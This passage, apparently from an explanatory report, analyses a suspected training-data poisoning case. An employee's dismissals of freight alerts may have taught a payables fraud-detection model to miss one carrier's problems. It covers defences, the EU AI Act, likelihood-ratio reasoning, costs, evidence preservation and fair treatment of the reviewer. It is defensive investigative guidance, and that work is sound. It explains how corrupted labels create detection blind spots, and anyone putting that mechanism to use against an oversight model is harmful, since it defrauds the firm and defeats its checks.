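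The comparison needs a fixed baseline as well as a recent one. If the team tolerates losing one freight problem per batch, and each quarter's batch causes exactly one such loss, every batch passes, but after two years the model misses eight problems it used to catch. An uncorrupted batch can also fail if the reference set is out of date, because training on the new invoices may worsen the model's results on the old ones.

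Another defence in Cinà and colleagues' survey trains many small models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so an attacker has to influence more models to change the result. If the distributor divided its data at random among ten models, each would receive about 40 of the 400 dismissals. Dividing it by reviewer would put all 400 in one part, and the other nine models could outvote the affected one. However, each small model would have only about 60 confirmed problems to learn from.

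There is little evidence that these methods work on tables of financial records. Cinà and colleagues note that the vast majority of poisoning research concerns image classification. The Spambase tests used a table with 54 word features, but only 200 training emails. In June 2026, Zeng and colleagues found that many defences for financial AI had been tested only on simplified benchmarks, and that private datasets made results hard to reproduce. The evidence is strong enough to justify using influence estimates to choose which records to relabel, but not to justify deleting records or batches automatically.

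### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, European law requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which the law calls "data poisoning". Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is close to what happens when a model's flags determine its next labels.

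The cybersecurity paragraph of the EU AI Act opens with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A reviewer with valid access who dismisses alerts is hard to describe as an unauthorised third party, although the later sentence on data poisoning does not repeat the phrase. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several other legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules.

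Most fraud-detection models fall outside Article 15 because they are not high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not final, limit this exception to systems whose main intended use is fraud detection. They also exclude systems that assess only companies from the categories that concern natural persons. Sole traders count as natural persons.

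The treatment of neighbouring systems is less uniform:

| System | Treatment under the draft guidance |
|---|---|
| Detects fraud in credit applications | Not high-risk if fraud detection is the main purpose |
| Detects money laundering | Outside the credit category unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Prices life or health insurance and also detects fraud | High-risk, unless the fraud feature is a distinct system |
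| Flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits | High-risk, even if a person makes the final decision |

The last row comes from the European Commission's published examples. The reasoning is that a flag can delay or stop a benefit someone depends on.

The distributor uses its model to find problems in supplier payments, not to assess anyone's credit, so Article 15 almost certainly does not apply. If the firm began using the flags to evaluate employees, it would have to check whether that use falls under the Act's employment category.

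The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start date, and that the rules will cover systems already in use when the duties begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

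## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to use the retrained model

Independent reviewers need about a month to relabel the 400 freight dismissals. In the meantime, the distributor must either keep using the April model or return to the one it trained in January. The evidence so far doesn't show whether anyone corrupted the training data, but the firm can estimate how likely corruption is and compare what each wrong choice would cost.

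### Signs of each cause

The table shows what a team would typically see under each of the four causes. The last column gives an innocent explanation for the pattern in the corruption column.

| Observation | Business change | Recording fault | Fraudster adaptation | Training-data corruption | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Starts on a contract or go-live date | Starts with a software release or data load | Starts after fraudsters learn what draws flags | Flags fall right after a retraining | Honest changes in the training data also take effect at a retraining |
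| Affected segment | Vendors or departments that changed | Every record that went through the faulty step | Payments by the fraudsters who adapted | One vendor or one kind of payment | Only that vendor changed its billing |
| Direction of error | Mostly false flags until the model retrains | False flags and missed problems | Old and new models both miss problems | The new model misses problems the old one catches | The model learned too much from honest dismissals |
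| Concentration by source or reviewer | Follows the changed vendors | One system or data load | A few vendors, no particular reviewer | One reviewer, data supplier or user account | That reviewer handles most of the alerts |
| Who benefits | The parties to a known contract | Nobody consistently | The fraudster | A vendor, or an employee with ties to it | The largest vendor loses the most flags |
| Agreement with outside records | Contracts, deliveries and payments agree | Outside records agree with each other but not with the file | Deliveries or contract rates contradict the invoices | Outside records contradict the labels or stored values | Someone misfiled a delivery record |
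| Response to removing suspect data | False flags return | Results return to normal | Little change | The model catches real problems again | Honest dismissals were hiding a few real problems too |

Official advice on timing is a poor guide to whether a change is drift or an attack. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with the FBI and other cybersecurity agencies, advises that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change more likely to be an attack. But it also lists a merger and a switch from miles to kilometres as causes of drift, and either can change the data overnight. In the freight case, the advice would make the consolidated invoices, which arrived suddenly in February, look more suspicious than dismissals that built up over a year.

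Almost any blind spot benefits some vendor, since every lost flag was on a vendor's payment. The benefit is stronger evidence of deliberate corruption when it is out of proportion to the vendor's size. Suppose 12 of the 40 April freight payments that only the old model flagged went to one carrier. That carrier sends 150 of the 2,400 monthly freight invoices, so its proportional share of the 40 would be two or three.

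Some methods start from a wrong prediction and trace it back to the training records that caused it, instead of removing suspect records to see what changes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that two such methods, *Poison Forensics* and GAS, gave suboptimal results on unbalanced training data. They may also do poorly on payables data, where only about one payment in 1,000 is a confirmed problem.

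### Estimating the probability of corruption

The team should compare the hypothesis that some of the training data was deliberately corrupted with the hypothesis that none was. Comparing corruption with business change would force the team to choose one when both may have occurred.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the training data has been corrupted, divided by its probability if the data has not. Forensic scientists use such ratios to state how strongly a finding supports one hypothesis over another. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes an effort to make this the standard method in nearly sixty European laboratories.

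Suppose that one in 50 drops of this size in the number of flags involves corruption, which gives starting odds of 1 to 49. Nobody has measured the real rate, so this figure is a judgment, and the probabilities in the table are illustrative too.

| Observation | If some corruption | If none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blind spot benefits one carrier | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| One reviewer made an unusual share of the dismissals | 60% | 10% | 6 |
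| A real business change matches the fall | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

The second ratio depends on how many alerts the reviewer handled. Suppose the assignment records show that this reviewer dismissed 400 of 410 alerts, or 98 percent, while the others dismissed 248 of 310, or 80 percent. This reviewer's rate is unusual, but the dismissals could still be honest if the reviewer mostly got alerts about routine shipments.

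The third ratio is below 1 because a matching business change is less likely if the training data was corrupted. It would then be more of a coincidence, although a dishonest reviewer might wait for one. If the data was not corrupted, something else must have made the flags fall, and the team will usually find it. The ratio isn't lower because most of the lost flags were at carriers whose invoices had not changed.

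Multiplying the starting odds by the three ratios gives

$$\frac{1}{49}\times 5\times 6\times 0.5=\frac{15}{49}$$

Odds of 15 to 49 are a probability of 15/64, or about 23 percent. The 25 flags that came back when the team retrained without the 400 dismissals have no separate likelihood ratio, because they would be about as likely if the dismissals were honest as if they were deliberate corruption.

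### Why overlapping evidence cannot simply be multiplied

The calculation assumes that the first two observations are independent whether or not there is corruption. They probably aren't. If one reviewer handles all the alerts about a carrier and honestly dismisses nearly all of them, the model learns to stop flagging that carrier, so a single work assignment produces both the concentrated dismissals and the blind spot.

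If $E_1$ is the blind spot, $E_2$ the concentrated dismissals, $C$ some corruption and $N$ none, the correct ratio for both together is

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid C)}{P(E_1\mid N)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,C)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,N)}$$

The second fraction covers only cases that already have a blind spot for one carrier. Suppose concentrated dismissals also appear in 30 percent of the honest cases, instead of 10 percent, and still appear in 60 percent of the corrupted ones. The ratio for the dismissals falls from 6 to 2, and the probability of corruption falls from 23 to 9 percent. If the dismissals add no information once the team knows about the blind spot, their ratio is 1 and the probability is 4.9 percent.

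A related mistake helped to convict a Dutch nurse, Lucia de Berk, of murdering patients. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describe how a criminologist multiplied p-values from three hospitals and told the court that the probability of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. Statisticians objected to the model, the data collection and the multiplication, and the true figure may have been as high as 1 in 25. The court acquitted her after a retrial in 2010.

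Multiplying p-values is wrong even when the tests are independent. Three hospitals with ordinary results, each with a p-value of 0.5, would give a product of 0.125, and adding more hospitals would lower it further.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the team found the pattern. If the team searched 20 reviewers across 12 vendor groups, it made 240 comparisons. A concentration with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any one comparison would appear in at least one of them about 21 percent of the time.

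### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

If there is no corruption, returning to the January model costs \$12,000 a month. That model flags 40 freight payments a month that the retrained model does not, and each costs \$300 in needless review and delayed payment.

If the training data has been corrupted, using the April model for the month would lead to an expected loss of \$200,000. This assumes the model misses four real problems among those 40 payments, and that each causes a \$50,000 loss before someone discovers it.

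If $p$ is the probability of corruption, the two expected costs are equal when

$$12{,}000\,(1-p)=200{,}000\,p$$

which gives $p=12/212$, or about 5.7 percent. At 23 percent, returning to the January model has an expected cost of about \$9,200, and using the April model about \$46,900. The firm should therefore hold the update. It should not do this after every retraining, because the starting odds alone give a probability of only 2 percent.

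The table shows how the probability changes with the starting odds and with the overlap between the first two observations.

| Starting odds | No overlap | Partial overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 199 | 7.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 to 49 | 23% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| 1 to 9 | 63% | 36% | 22% |

Six of the nine results are above 5.7 percent. With starting odds of 1 to 49, the decision changes only if the overlap is nearly complete. The team can quickly check this by finding out whether the reviewer handled most of the alerts about the favoured carrier. That check is probably a better use of its time than debating the starting odds.

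If the expected losses were \$50,000 instead of \$200,000, the firm would need a probability of at least 19 percent to justify holding the update. The estimate of 23 percent would still be high enough, but the estimate of 9 percent would not.

The comparison also assumes that an honestly trained April model misses nothing the old one would catch. If it missed one \$50,000 problem a month, using it would cost more than the \$12,000 of needless reviews, even with no chance of corruption. A careless reviewer's wrong dismissals also damage the model as much as a dishonest one's. If there is a 10 percent chance of serious honest errors in the cases without corruption, the probability that the model has learned from many wrong labels is about 31 percent.

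### Preserving evidence and limiting the damage

The firm should first preserve the evidence, because changing models or repairing labels can overwrite it. It should copy both models, their training snapshots, the original scores, the full history of dispositions, the alert assignments and the access logs. It should also suspend any scheduled deletion of these records.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises investigators to record what they do and to protect the integrity and provenance of the evidence. It notes that not every incident needs a formal chain of custody, a log of who held each item and when. The freight case could end in an employment dispute or a prosecution, so a chain of custody is worth keeping. NIST's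 *Incident Response* page lists detailed guides, including one on chain of custody and one on preserving digital evidence.

The firm can then replace the April model only where it is suspect. If checks find no trouble outside freight, the January model could score the 2,400 monthly freight payments and the April model the other 47,600, which would keep any improvements the April model has made there. The two models' scores may be on different scales, so each group of payments needs its own quota of flags, such as 55 for freight and 445 for the rest.

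Temporary rules can cover problems that both models might miss. The Federal Reserve guidance mentions "overlays", adjustments to a model's output, as one response when a model no longer performs as expected. The distributor could send every invoice over \$10,000 from the favoured carrier to manual review. If 10 percent of the carrier's invoices are that large, staff would review 15 a month.

Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each containment measure should last. Their examples range from an emergency workaround that someone must remove within hours to a permanent solution. The freight rule could expire when the relabelling ends, unless someone renews it.

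The firm can restrict access by blocking changes to the training table outside the scheduled loads and requiring a second person to approve every freight dismissal. The NSA guidance also recommends an append-only record of data changes, with each revision signed by the person who made it.

Restricting access may alert a dishonest employee. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that observing an attacker for longer conflicts with returning quickly to normal operations. They warn that deliberately delaying can be dangerous, and advise consulting the legal department before diverting an attacker into a monitored environment. The second approval is a reasonable compromise for the distributor because it protects new payments while internal audit continues its tests.

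The team should also leave the 400 dismissed payments, and any later freight dismissals that nobody has checked, out of the July retraining until it has independent verdicts on them.

Someone outside the payables and modelling teams should approve these measures in writing. The approval should record the starting odds, the ratios and the costs before the relabelling result arrives, so that nobody can adjust them to fit it. It should also state the conditions for releasing the update. To bring the probability of corruption from 23 percent to below 5.7 percent, the relabelling result would have to be at least about five times as likely without corruption as with it. The April model would also need to pass its ordinary validation.

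### Choosing which earlier model to restore

The January model's training data may include some of the same dismissals. If the reviewer made the 400 dismissals at a steady rate, the training data for older models includes fewer of them.

| Model | Training window | Number of the 400 included |
|---|---|---|
| April, this year | April to March | 400 |
| January | January to December | 300 |
| October | October to September | 200 |
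| July | July to June | 100 |
| April, last year | April to March | 0 |

Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. The January model still flagged about 60 freight payments a month, which is reassuring, but the number may have been higher before the dismissals began. The training data for last year's April model includes none of the 400 dismissals, though it may include earlier ones by the same reviewer, and it has no consolidated invoices. The team should test all the candidates on the trusted reference set and choose the newest one that still catches the known freight problems.

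Holding the update is also less valuable if the January model is partly corrupted. Suppose the January model already misses half of the problems, so \$100,000 of the \$200,000 in losses would occur even if the firm held the update. The expected costs of holding and using the update are then equal when the probability of corruption is 10.7 percent. The firm should still hold the update at 23 percent but not at 9 percent.

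### Rechecking payments already cleared

Restoring an older model protects only future payments. The team also has to recheck payments that the firm cleared while the suspected problem existed, using separate start dates for the model and the dismissals.

The April model's blind spot began when the firm started using it, so reviewers should begin with the 40 April freight payments that only the old model flagged, because the firm may still be able to recover some of them. The dismissals go back at least a year, and the relabelling covers the 400 known dismissals. If many verdicts from the earliest months prove false, the team should keep going back a quarter at a time until the rate of false verdicts is no higher than for other reviewers.

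Nelson and colleagues warn that after a superficial search, a team can underestimate an incident and let it continue on other targets. The look-back should therefore include samples of the reviewer's dismissals outside freight and of other people's dismissals for the favoured carrier. If several reviewers wrongly cleared that carrier, the carrier may have deceived them all with false documents. When the team confirms a problem, it should correct the training label and pursue the payment.

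### Treating the reviewer fairly

The 23 percent estimate is the probability that somebody corrupted the data. The probability that this reviewer did it is lower, because a supervisor may have overruled verdicts or someone else may have used the reviewer's account. If the reviewer is responsible in 60 percent of corruption cases, that probability is about 14 percent.

A 5.7 percent probability of guilt is enough to justify a reversible change of model, because running the wrong one for a month could cost \$200,000, but it is far too low to justify an accusation. If a firm accused people at that probability, about 94 of every 100 accusations would be false.

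Green and colleagues describe the same two uncertainties in medical cases, where investigators may not know whether there was a crime, let alone who committed it. In 1988, US prosecutors charged the nurse Jane Bolding after an analysis found that her patients were 47.5 times as likely to have a cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. An expert put the odds of a coincidence at about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her, finding that the evidence at most placed her at the scene. Even when coincidence is very unlikely, there may still be other innocent causes, such as differences in patients or staffing.

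They also warn about circular evidence. A pathologist who knows that a suspect was on duty may be more likely to call a death suspicious, which raises the number of suspicious deaths counted against the suspect. They recommend that a lead investigator know the whole case while the specialists see only what they need. At the distributor, internal audit could lead the investigation while the relabellers judge the invoices blind.

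The investigation also needs advice from people with no stake in the result. Green and colleagues point out that hospital managers may find it easier to blame one employee than to admit that staffing decisions contributed to deaths. A payables manager who pressed reviewers to clear alerts quickly would have a similar reason to blame one of them. Investigators should keep evidence of such pressure as carefully as evidence of misconduct.

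Nelson and colleagues recommend notifying human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred. The distributor has not established that it has, but it makes sense to ask human resources and a lawyer for advice before anyone questions the reviewer. If the evidence later justifies questions, the reviewer should be able to see the disputed invoices and explain their decisions before the firm reaches a finding. Until then, the firm can apply the second approval to everyone who reviews freight. In its written decision to hold the April model, it can state that freight labels are under review without naming anyone.
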